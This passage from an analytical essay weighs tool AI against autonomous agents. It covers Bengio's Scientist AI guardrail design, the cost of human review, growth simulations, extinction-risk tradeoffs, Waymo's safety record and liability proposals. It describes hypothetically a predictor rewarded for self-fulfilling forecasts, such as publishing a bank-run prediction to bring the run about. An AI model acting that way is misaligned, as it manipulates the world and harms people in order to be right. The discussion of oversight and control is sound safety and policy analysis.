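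The second stage trains a predictor. Given a statement y and some context x, it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. It is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the evidence and a set of starting assumptions. The predictor can answer at once, or it can work more slowly with a second component that suggests explanations made up of intermediate statements. For a mathematical conjecture, these statements might be the steps of a proof sketch. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over several explanations. Users can read the explanations as well as the final probability.

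In the third stage, ordinary code decides whether to release the answer. The predictor estimates how much the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and the code withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The measure is the change in the logarithm of the odds. If the harm has a 0.1% chance when the system gives no answer and a 1% chance when it answers, the odds rise about tenfold and the log-odds by about 2.3. A limit of 2 would block the answer.

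Scientist AI differs most from current practice in a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, which forbids training from rewarding the predictor for anything its answers bring about. A system rewarded for forecasts that come true could learn to publish a forecast of a bank run because publishing it would help cause the run. Scientist AI may predict the effect of publishing, but it trains on a fixed dataset and gets no reward if the bank fails. If researchers later record the outcome, they can add it only to the dataset for a future version.

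The safety argument depends on an inequality. At any stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. These are arguments about plausibility, and nobody has measured R or C for a real system. The bound also doesn't cover ordinary errors, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent somebody builds around the predictor.

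Scientist AI could avoid part of the loss that Gwern describes. Bengio argues in his online summary of the 2025 paper that probabilistic predictions are enough to design experiments, without a reinforcement-learning agent. The materials test shows how this might work. If a predictor gives the material a 50% chance of failing at 500 degrees, a test at that temperature is the most informative. Repeating the calculation leads to the same ten tests, though somebody would still have to run them.

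An AI system that doesn't act on its own would probably lose more elsewhere. R1 improved through training that rewarded the model for its own successful attempts, and a predictor trained only on fixed data couldn't use that method in the same way. Scientist AI might learn as much from a large collection of proofs and experimental results, but Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for preparing the data, not a finished procedure. Sampling several explanations for each answer would also take more computation than answering directly. For jobs that need action, Bengio and colleagues put the agency in separate code that people can audit and the predictor can block. A commenter on Bengio's summary thought this distinction between predictor and agent was too sharp, since a program that grades chess moves becomes a player once somebody labels its output as moves.

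LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in June 2025 to build the system, has funding but has not published a test of it. It began with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing power to train and evaluate core components, as LawZero announced in *LawZero advances safe-by-design AI with support from NVIDIA*. Two months later Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero's announcement.

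The experiments on LawZero's research page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a sentence, the model could often identify which sentence it was. These results may help researchers learn whether a model can tell when it is in training, but they don't show how well Scientist AI would predict.

Scientist AI will first be sold as a guardrail for other companies' agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would forecast the consequences before the patch was installed, and independent checks would cover the rest of the system. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would help agents compete, so its early sales would be weak evidence of demand for AI that doesn't act.

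### The cost of human approval

An AI that takes 6 seconds per step would finish a 100-step job in 10 minutes unsupervised. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each step, the job takes 210 minutes, 95% of which is review. If the person reviews only five steps, it takes 20 minutes.

Faster AI makes the comparison worse for the supervised versions:

| Arrangement | 6 seconds a step | 0.6 seconds a step |
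|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Review of 5 steps | 20 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Review of all 100 steps | 210 minutes | 201 minutes |

Making the AI ten times as fast shortens the fully reviewed job by only 4%. The unsupervised agent goes from 21 to 201 times as fast as the fully reviewed process. Even a job with five reviews drops from half the agent's speed to an eleventh of it.

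Review also limits how many jobs a firm can run at once. In an eight-hour day, one person could fully review two jobs, with some time left over, or review 48 jobs five times each. A firm with unsupervised agents could run as many jobs as its computers allow. These figures assume that the reviewer responds immediately. If each request waits half an hour, five reviews add two and a half hours of waiting to each job.

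Reviewing five of the hundred steps protects people only if those five include the risky ones. If one step is harmful and the reviewer picks five at random, there is a 95% chance of missing it. A person or program therefore has to recognise the risky steps beforehand. Deleting a database or paying an invoice is easy to flag, but a subtle error in a calculation is not. Karnofsky suggested a gradual approach, in which people stop reviewing a kind of step after it has proved reliable. Another way to choose would be to use a guardrail like the one LawZero plans, which would add less than two minutes to the job if it took one second per step.

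For some work the delay hardly matters. If an AI designs an experiment that then takes two weeks in a laboratory, an extra 200 minutes of review lengthens the project by 1%. High-frequency trading, however, would be unworkable if it had to wait for even one review. Gwern notes that this speed is also risky, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, where people struggled to understand a software failure and intervene before the losses mounted.

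### People, AI, and both together

The table is based on the assumption that review improves the work, or at least does no harm. Experiments suggest that the effect of review depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform the better partner when that partner was the person, but not when it was the AI, where combining the two tended to reduce performance. Most of these experiments used AI much weaker than today's, so the AI is probably the stronger partner more often now.

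*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) found an extreme version of that loss in an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly, but the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always take up a correct suggestion.

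Other novices have gained a great deal from AI. Clark reports a 2026 trial in which people without specialist training attempted difficult biology tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Access to language models raised their average accuracy from about 5% with internet access alone to over 17%. But the groups were small, and on one of the two largest tests the models made almost no difference.

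The best evidence from ordinary work comes from programming. METR, a group that evaluates AI, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. That result is out of date. In February 2026 METR estimated that developers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error included no gain. It suspected the real gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

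Two field studies allow a rough comparison between assistants and agents. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) covers 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those who received a coding assistant, which suggests the next few lines as a person types, completed about 26% more tasks. *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Sarkar, 2025) covers companies using Cursor, a programming tool whose agent writes and edits whole files. After the agent became the default, finished code changes rose by 39% relative to companies that did not use Cursor.

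The 13-point gap doesn't measure the value of autonomy, because the studies counted different things in different years, only the assistant study assigned access at random, and the agents used newer models. Developers could still reject what Cursor's agent produced, so the Cursor study compares two levels of human involvement and doesn't include a case without any.

On tasks with a known right answer, then, a human reviewer is increasingly likely to lower the average score. But a reviewer who makes routine work slightly worse may still be worth having if they prevent one disastrous payment or deletion, and none of these experiments was designed to measure whether reviewers prevent such errors.

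### Is human checking the scarce resource?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper by researchers at MIT, Washington University in St. Louis and UCLA, treats people's capacity to check work as the main limit on an economy full of agents. In Clark's summary, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result is "biologically bottlenecked" because it depends on human attention. Agents then produce more than people can check. Measured output rises, but some of it only looks like what people wanted, and hidden errors accumulate.

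This account of what might happen is coherent, but it is weak evidence that human checking is the limit. The scarcity is an assumption of the model, and the summary includes no measurement of it. Clark also found the theoretical sections unconvincing and suspected that AI had written parts of them. Whether the assumption holds depends on the task. The Iris proofs needed no human checker, but a business strategy or a medical recommendation does need one.

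When people have to check the work, the limited time they have for checking affects agents as well as tools. An unsupervised agent finishes the 100-step job in 10 minutes, but a customer who can't use the result without a 40-minute audit waits 50 minutes. The version with five reviews takes 20 minutes, so it is faster if those reviews make the audit unnecessary. A customer willing to skip the audit gets the job in 10 minutes and accepts whatever errors are in it.

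## How large an economic gap do growth models predict?

Agents that save time on individual jobs should also make a whole economy grow faster than one that uses only tools. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2025) simulated both economies 1,000 times over the years 2025 to 2045. On average, the economy with agents ended up 3.55 times as large as the one with only tools. Extreme simulations pull that average up, and in a typical simulation the ratio was about 1.65.

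### Tool World and Agent World

In Sytsma's Tool World, people do all the work. The economy's yearly output is

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

where K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, H is the number of human workers and A is the level of technology, which determines how much each worker can produce. The exponent α, set at 0.35, is capital's share of output. AI tools enter the equation only through A, because they help human researchers improve technology.

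In Agent World, AI also joins the workforce:

Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

Here N is the number of agents and ω is the number of human workers each agent can replace. If ω is 3, a million agents add as much labour as three million people.

Research improves technology in both worlds:

yearly increase in A = λ × R × A^φ

R is the research effort, and Sytsma chooses the constant λ so that productivity starts out growing by 0.9% a year. With φ at 0.45, ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of A lowers its growth rate by roughly 30% unless research effort rises. In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers multiplied by 1.1 to 1.9, depending on how much the tools help them. In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus the research agents, each counted as 1 to 20 people.

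The number of agents depends on computing power, which can grow much faster than a human population. Sytsma assumes that the price of computing falls 15% a year, so a dollar in 2045 buys about 26 times as much as in 2025. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also replicate themselves. Sytsma represents this by letting each unit of hardware support more agents as prices fall, up to 26 times as many by 2045. The agents raise output, and part of that output buys computers to run more agents. Tool World has no such loop, and its workforce grows by less than 1% a year.

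Sytsma grades the parameters by how much evidence supports them:

| Evidence | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of output, wear on physical capital, population growth, saving |
| Moderate | How fast ideas get harder to find, number of human researchers, fall in computing prices |
| Weak | How much tools help researchers, share of output spent on computing hardware (0.3% to 10%) |
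| None | Work done by each agent (1 to 10 people), research done by each agent, agents per unit of computing power, timing and strength of self-replication, whether agents make ideas harder or easier to find |

The results depend most on parameters with little or no evidence behind them. The best predictor of the growth gap is the number of agents that a unit of computing power supports, which Sytsma varies a thousandfold. Spending on computing hardware and the agents' research ability also matter a lot.

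Even the low end of that thousandfold range may overstate how much computing power an agent needs. Sytsma cites an estimate of the human brain's computing power which implies that an agent needs about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day to do a day's work. (A petaFLOP-day is the amount of computation done in 24 hours at 10^15 operations a second.) The lowest value in the simulations is 100 petaFLOP-days, about 400 times as much.

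### The average run and the typical run

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The mean gap in growth is 3.8 percentage points a year and the median gap is 2.6. If both economies grew at their mean rates for 20 years, Agent World would be about 2.1 times as large as Tool World. At the median rates, it would be about 1.65 times as large. Both figures are far below the headline ratio of 3.55.

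The headline figure is higher because compounding gives extreme runs a disproportionate effect on the average. For example, in ten hypothetical simulations, Tool World always grows by 2% a year, while Agent World grows by 4.6% in nine and 16.6% in the tenth, a mean of 5.8%. After 20 years, Agent World's economy is 1.65 times as large as Tool World's in the first nine runs and 14.5 times as large in the tenth. The average ratio is 2.9, well above the ratio in nine of the ten runs. Some of Sytsma's simulations are much more extreme, with Agent World's output several orders of magnitude above Tool World's.

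Even the typical gap is large by historical standards. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would double relative to Tool World's about every 28 years, and at the mean rates about every 19. In most runs, Agent World starts to pull ahead only after 10 to 15 years, so the gap is still widening when the simulations stop.

Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. This happened when computing power supported few agents and those agents were barely better than people. The reason may be that the Agent World research equation leaves out the help that AI tools give human researchers, so an economy with very few agents does slightly less research than one with tools. In reality, a country that allowed agents could keep its tools, so these runs are poor evidence that tools can outperform agents.

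### Why the gains come so late

Growth accelerates sharply in simulations where agents make up at least 90% of researchers. For these simulations, Sytsma's report gives inconsistent figures for Agent World's lead in annual growth by 2045: at least 25 percentage points in the summary, over 15 in the introduction and over 30 in the results. The lead is marginal where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers.

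Sytsma attributes the threshold to each further advance taking more work as technology improves. Even in the runs with the most agents, productivity growth slows until about 2040. It then recovers because the number of agents starts to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

Much of the threshold also follows from arithmetic, because a very high agent share of researchers mostly reflects a very large number of agents. The number of human researchers changes slowly, so when agents make up half of all researchers, the research workforce has only doubled. At 90% it is ten times its original size, and at 99% it is a hundred times.

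A rule that required one human researcher for every agent would limit the research workforce to twice its human size, which would rule out most of the acceleration. Requiring a safety guarantee for each agent would make agents more expensive but would not limit their number.

Physical limits might prevent the acceleration anyway. Many of the runs end with millions or billions of agents, and Sytsma includes no explicit limit on electricity or chip manufacturing. The report cites a forecast that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level.

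### Testing the assumptions

Sytsma assumes that agents reliably serve human goals, which nobody can yet ensure. The assumption fits the world after a successful halt better than the present one, because the conditions for lifting the halt are meant to establish that advanced AI is safe. If a halt collapsed early, agents might cause accidents or worse, and the model doesn't include those losses.

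The model also has no transition costs, so workers replaced by agents move straight into other useful activities and nobody resists the change. In a later paper, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, Sytsma writes that AI's effects may take time to play out, as those of electricity and the internet did. Since Agent World usually pulls ahead only after 10 to 15 years, a ten-year delay would push most of the gap beyond 2045.

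The assumption that agents can replace people completely affects the extreme runs more than the typical one. If people still had to do a fifth of all work, output per person could rise at most fivefold without better technology or extra capital, however many agents there were. That limit would rule out the most explosive runs, but a ratio of 1.65 would be possible even if people had to do 60% of the work. Sytsma notes that studies of existing AI find it complements human labour, which makes the explosive runs even less plausible.

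Tool World's extra growth of 0.2 points a year may be an underestimate, because the equations include AI's help to researchers but no direct benefit to programmers, accountants or nurses. The trials of coding assistants found substantial gains among ordinary developers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compares two estimates of AI's overall effect. The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the most exposed countries. An analysis with the Wharton Budget Model puts the long-run gain below 0.04 points a year.

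If tools alone could deliver the OECD's range for 20 years, Tool World would grow by 2.2% to 3.1% a year. Agent World, growing at its median rate, would then end up 1.3 to 1.6 times as large as Tool World, instead of 1.65 times. This comparison favors tools because it leaves out the help that better tools would also give workers in Agent World. Even so, most of the gap would remain unless tools reached the top of the range.

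Models of full automation often predict much faster growth than Sytsma's average. According to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that automating all work within 20 years would raise growth to about 18% a year, while wages fell by about 85%. Newer models let users vary the assumptions, which is sensible when the most important numbers are guesses. *GATE* (2025), hosted by the research group Epoch AI, lets them adjust parameters and policies, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets them enter their own predictions about AI's abilities and see the resulting economy.

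### Where rivals and guarantees would fit

Tool World and Agent World are alternative futures for one economy, so neither can trade with the other, copy its technology or take its customers. The ratio of 1.65 is therefore a poor guide to how much business a tool maker would lose to an agent maker. A hospital might prefer a diagnostic tool even in a country where agents produce most of the growth. But a firm that used only tools could lose its market to a firm with agents long before the two futures differed much in national output.

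*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a follow-up, models a leader and a follower in the same world, two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. In some simulations, technology spreads to the follower and the gap closes. In others, the leader learns from using its AI, reinvests the profits and gains a lead the follower can never close, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. The follower does best if it acts while the gap is still small. Both economies pursue the same general AI, however, so the model still doesn't compare tools with agents. It again assumes perfect substitution and no alignment failures.

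Neither of Sytsma's models has a category for agents with safety guarantees. Since guaranteed-safe AI can act on its own, it could belong in Agent World, with each agent doing somewhat less work or needing more computing power.

Sytsma's results allow a rough estimate of how much that would slow growth. Across the simulations, a 1% increase in the number of AI researchers goes with about 0.03 percentage points more annual growth. If guarantees required 10% more computing power per agent, there would be about 9% fewer agents and growth would fall by about 0.3 points, a modest loss compared with an average lead of 3.8 points. If guarantees halved the number of agents, growth would fall by about 2 points, more than half of the lead.

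These figures are only indicative, because the extreme runs make the relationship steeper than it would be in a typical economy. They also leave out work that nobody can specify well enough to verify, which agents with guarantees might have to refuse. Still, they suggest that requiring inexpensive guarantees could sacrifice much less economic output than banning agents. So far, sufficiently cheap guarantees exist only for narrow software.

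### How much safety would justify slower growth?

Sytsma calculated that the unmodelled benefits of Tool World, such as safety or stability, would have to equal a one-off benefit worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP to make up for its lower output until 2045. The lower figure applies to a very risk-averse government, which gives less weight to the small chance of explosive growth. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the benefit would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times annual GDP.

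Charles Jones shows how to convert these sums into risks of death in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, somewhat more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

By this measure, 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP is equivalent to a risk of death of about 1.0% to 2.4%. Over the period to 2045, restricting AI to tools would be worth the lost GDP if it removed a one-off extinction risk of that size. Over the longer horizon, it would have to remove a risk of about 2% to 6.5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who accepted those estimates would usually favour tools, provided that restricting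 agents removed most of the risk. If agents appeared elsewhere, a country that restricted them would lose the growth and still face much of the risk.

Delay is also expensive. Sytsma estimates that reaching self-replicating agents a year sooner is worth about 60% of annual GDP in the median run, with results ranging from 20% at the 5th percentile to 380% at the 95th. At Jones's valuation, 60% of GDP is equivalent to a risk of death of about 0.5%. The first year of a halt would therefore justify its cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least half a percentage point. A long halt would need to keep lowering the risk by similar amounts, although more distant years count for less.

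The answer also depends on how much people value becoming richer. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries an annual risk of extinction. It is worth continuing to use the AI as long as

risk per year × value of a year of life < growth per year

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at 6 for the average American. If the annual risk is 1%, the left side is 6%, which is below 10%, so society should start using the AI. If the risk is 2%, the left side is 12% and society should not start at all.

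People value their lives more as they get richer, so society should eventually stop using the AI even if the risk stays at 1% a year. When it should stop depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. At a risk aversion of 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction and 57% more consumption.

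Jones also calculated the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for permanently faster growth, when the alternative is growth of 2% a year. That is also Tool World's average rate, so Sytsma's growth rates can go straight into Jones's formula:

| Risk aversion | 4.6% growth (Agent World median) | 5.8% growth (Agent World mean) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 15% | 21% | 35% | 93% |
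| 2 | 2.9% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The last two columns are Jones's own results. At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the growth rate makes little difference. Even infinite consumption would not justify an 8% chance of extinction, because people in rich countries are already fairly close to the ceiling on utility. So whether Agent World would grow by 5% or 18% a year matters less to this decision than the size of the risk.

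Longer lives change the result much more, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29% at a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at 3. This is a strong argument for agents only if tools could not produce the same cures. Aguirre expects tools to produce them more slowly, in which case the medical advantage of agents would be only the benefit of getting the cures sooner.

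Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious, finding that with growth of 30% a year and a risk aversion of 1.5, society should accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but the table shows a probability of 0.0028.) Much of the difference from Jones comes from how highly they value being alive. Their figures imply that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's model. That is hard to reconcile with how people trade money against danger in ordinary life, so their threshold is probably too low. At a risk aversion of 1, the acceptable risk in the same model is 45%.

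Society could also pay to make agents safer instead of doing without them. In the 2025 paper, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk is worthwhile in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. The average across the simulations is above 8%. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. A budget of that size could cover a lot of verification overhead, but it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk.

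### Adopting agents gradually

A government can revisit its choice between tools and agents. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that allows faster growth but may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

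For example, suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, there is about a 10% chance each year that this becomes clear. After 10 years without such evidence, they should put the chance that it is disastrous at about 27%, and after 20 years at about 12%. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Adoption is usually slow at first and speeds up later.

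When potential damages are large and grow with the technology's power, a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly. This is because the damage from a disaster also grows faster, and a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. The result holds even though the people in the model are risk-neutral.

Gradual adoption is compatible with Sytsma's finding that partial use of agents in research brings only marginal gains, if partial use is a stage on the way to full use. In that case, the largest gains are only delayed. Permanent partial use would be much worse, since it would carry some of the risk without ever leading to the fastest growth.

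Acemoglu and Lensman's argument supports a cautious release after a halt better than it supports the halt itself. They assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. During a halt on training, nobody would gain experience with more powerful systems, so years without harm would be much weaker evidence that those systems were safe. Tom Houlden's online extension of Jones's model, *The AI Dilemma*, examines pauses directly. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a temporary pause is the best choice in some cases.

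These calculations describe what a government acting in everyone's interest should do, but companies have different incentives. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a risky technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. Firms may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors, because the most profitable uses can also be the most harmful. Taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

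## Would buyers, insurers and regulators prefer the safer system?

A safer system can win customers if buyers can see that it is safer, or if sellers have to pay for the harm their products cause. Driverless cars are the best test so far. The company with the strongest safety record leads the market, and two less careful rivals have left it. But regulators caused much of this by suspending licences or threatening to. Most AI agents need no licence, and the worst losses they could cause would fall on people who never bought them.

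### Bad control as bad business

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to keep AI under human control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". A firm loses money if its agent pays the wrong suppliers or deletes a client's records, so it has its own reason to want an agent it can control better.

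A preference for safety doesn't help every kind of safe system. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. They expect that either the person will start approving without looking or a less safe product will take the market. They have more confidence in audits, monitoring, automatic stops, limits on what a system can access, and reversible actions, and they also mention formal verification. They therefore expect the successful product to be an agent with limits around it, which is closer to guaranteed-safe AI than to a tool that waits for permission at every step.

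Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets often fail to reward safety. American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early aviation companies all competed by cutting corners on safety. Customers and workers couldn't easily judge the danger, and the companies didn't pay for most of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of competition ends once regulation makes companies pay for the harm, so they want safety rules wherever market incentives fall short.

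### Waymo and its rivals

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that developed self-driving cars:

| Company | Approach to safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Alphabet) | Cautious expansion, voluntary publication of data | Best safety record of the four |
| Cruise (General Motors) | Faster expansion, worse safety record | Lost its licence and closed |
| Uber | Lax safety culture | Sold its self-driving unit |
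| Tesla | Aggressive, often accused of testing on its customers | Still competing, but faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny |

They believe that safety helped to cause these results, and Cruise's history supports this view. In August 2023, days after a state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, approved all-day paid service in San Francisco, a Cruise taxi collided with an emergency vehicle (Interconnects, *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*). That October, another Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a different vehicle had knocked the person into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits the same month, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Uber's self-driving unit never recovered from a 2018 crash in which one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

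However, four companies are too few to separate safety from other advantages. Waymo started earlier than the others, and Alphabet could afford years of losses. When General Motors gave up on Cruise, it cited the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market. The regulator also did more than passengers to take Cruise off the road. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that without sufficient regulation and clear standards, companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly.

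By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 180 instead of 1,020), and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

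An independent study supports this. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years, and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often.

California restricted Waymo despite this record. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, and its fixes had not solved the problem. To return,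 it has to show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City rides continued. It also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update before it announced the recall.

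Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two further problems that federal investigators are examining. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it, and in January one of the cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Waymo lost its freeway business over incidents that it says caused no collisions or injuries. The human benchmark in its safety data leaves out freeways, so its good average was little evidence of safety on them. A regulator that acts on incidents like these might favour a product with a guarantee against a specific failure. A rule such as "never enter a closed lane" is easy to state, but it is much harder to prove that a car's cameras will recognise every closed lane.

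The comparison is good evidence that a safer agent can beat a less safe one. It is weaker evidence for guaranteed-safe AI, because Waymo relies on engineering evidence and miles driven, not a mathematical proof that its cars are safe. It doesn't support the case for tool AI, because the tool in this market is software that assists a human driver, and Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

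### How liability and insurance change the price

Liability can make a safer product cheaper to sell even if it costs more to run. Suppose an ordinary agent costs $50,000 a year to run and has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of damage, while a safer agent costs $70,000 and has a 0.1% chance. If the seller is liable for the damage, the expected annual cost is $100,000 for the ordinary agent and $75,000 for the safer one.

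| Yearly cost to the seller | Ordinary agent | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Total if the seller pays for all damage | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Total if the seller pays for a tenth of it | $55,000 | $70,500 |

The safer agent has the lower total cost only if the seller has to pay for more than about 44% of the damage. This is the earlier break-even condition for safety guarantees, from the seller's perspective.

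Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a regular payment. *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026) cites research by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims and 88% fewer property-damage claims over 25 million miles of Waymo's driving. If liability cover for a human-driven taxi costs 20 cents a mile and a driverless taxi has 90% fewer claims, an insurer could charge about 2 cents a mile to cover the driverless one. At 50,000 miles a year, the operator would save about $9,000 per car annually.

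Insurers can offer such discounts only if they can estimate the risk. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks, an insurer would have to see about three million tasks without a failure. The developer might replace the underlying model before the agent had completed that many. A proof could give the insurer evidence on the first day, which would be a commercial advantage for guaranteed-safe AI. The insurer would still have to judge whether the world model behind the proof was accurate.

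### Aguirre's liability proposal

Aguirre wants to use liability to steer companies away from full AGI. Under ordinary US law, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to show that a particular company was at fault. That is difficult when nobody fully understands the system and several companies helped build it. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so their makers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken care. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies responsible would be liable and would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

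Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive, trained with relatively little computation, or guaranteed to be safe and controllable. Except for the limit on computation, this would take a safety case, a documented argument that an agency or accredited auditor had approved. A separate licensing scheme would set the conditions for release:

| System | Liability | Conditions for release |
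|---|---|---|
| Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Ordinary | None |
| Strong in one | Ordinary, with a safety case | Sometimes a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Ordinary, with a safety case | Safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Strict, unless guaranteed safe | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, plus a permanent off switch |

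Both guaranteed-safe AI and tool AI would gain a price advantage over unrestricted agents. A narrow medical tool could easily qualify as passive, but a general system such as Scientist AI might have more trouble, because Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it would stay passive after modest modification. Many chatbots would fail that test, since a programmer can turn one into an agent by writing a fairly short program that carries out its suggestions.

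Aguirre hopes companies will respond to high liability by not building full AGI until they can make it trustworthy. Liability set that high would be close to a ban, although a company could still take the risk. One attraction of liability is that legislators could clarify it quickly, without waiting for detailed technical standards. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. But Aguirre doesn't think liability alone can prevent large-scale harm, and also wants regulators like those for aircraft and medicines.

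### Aviation software

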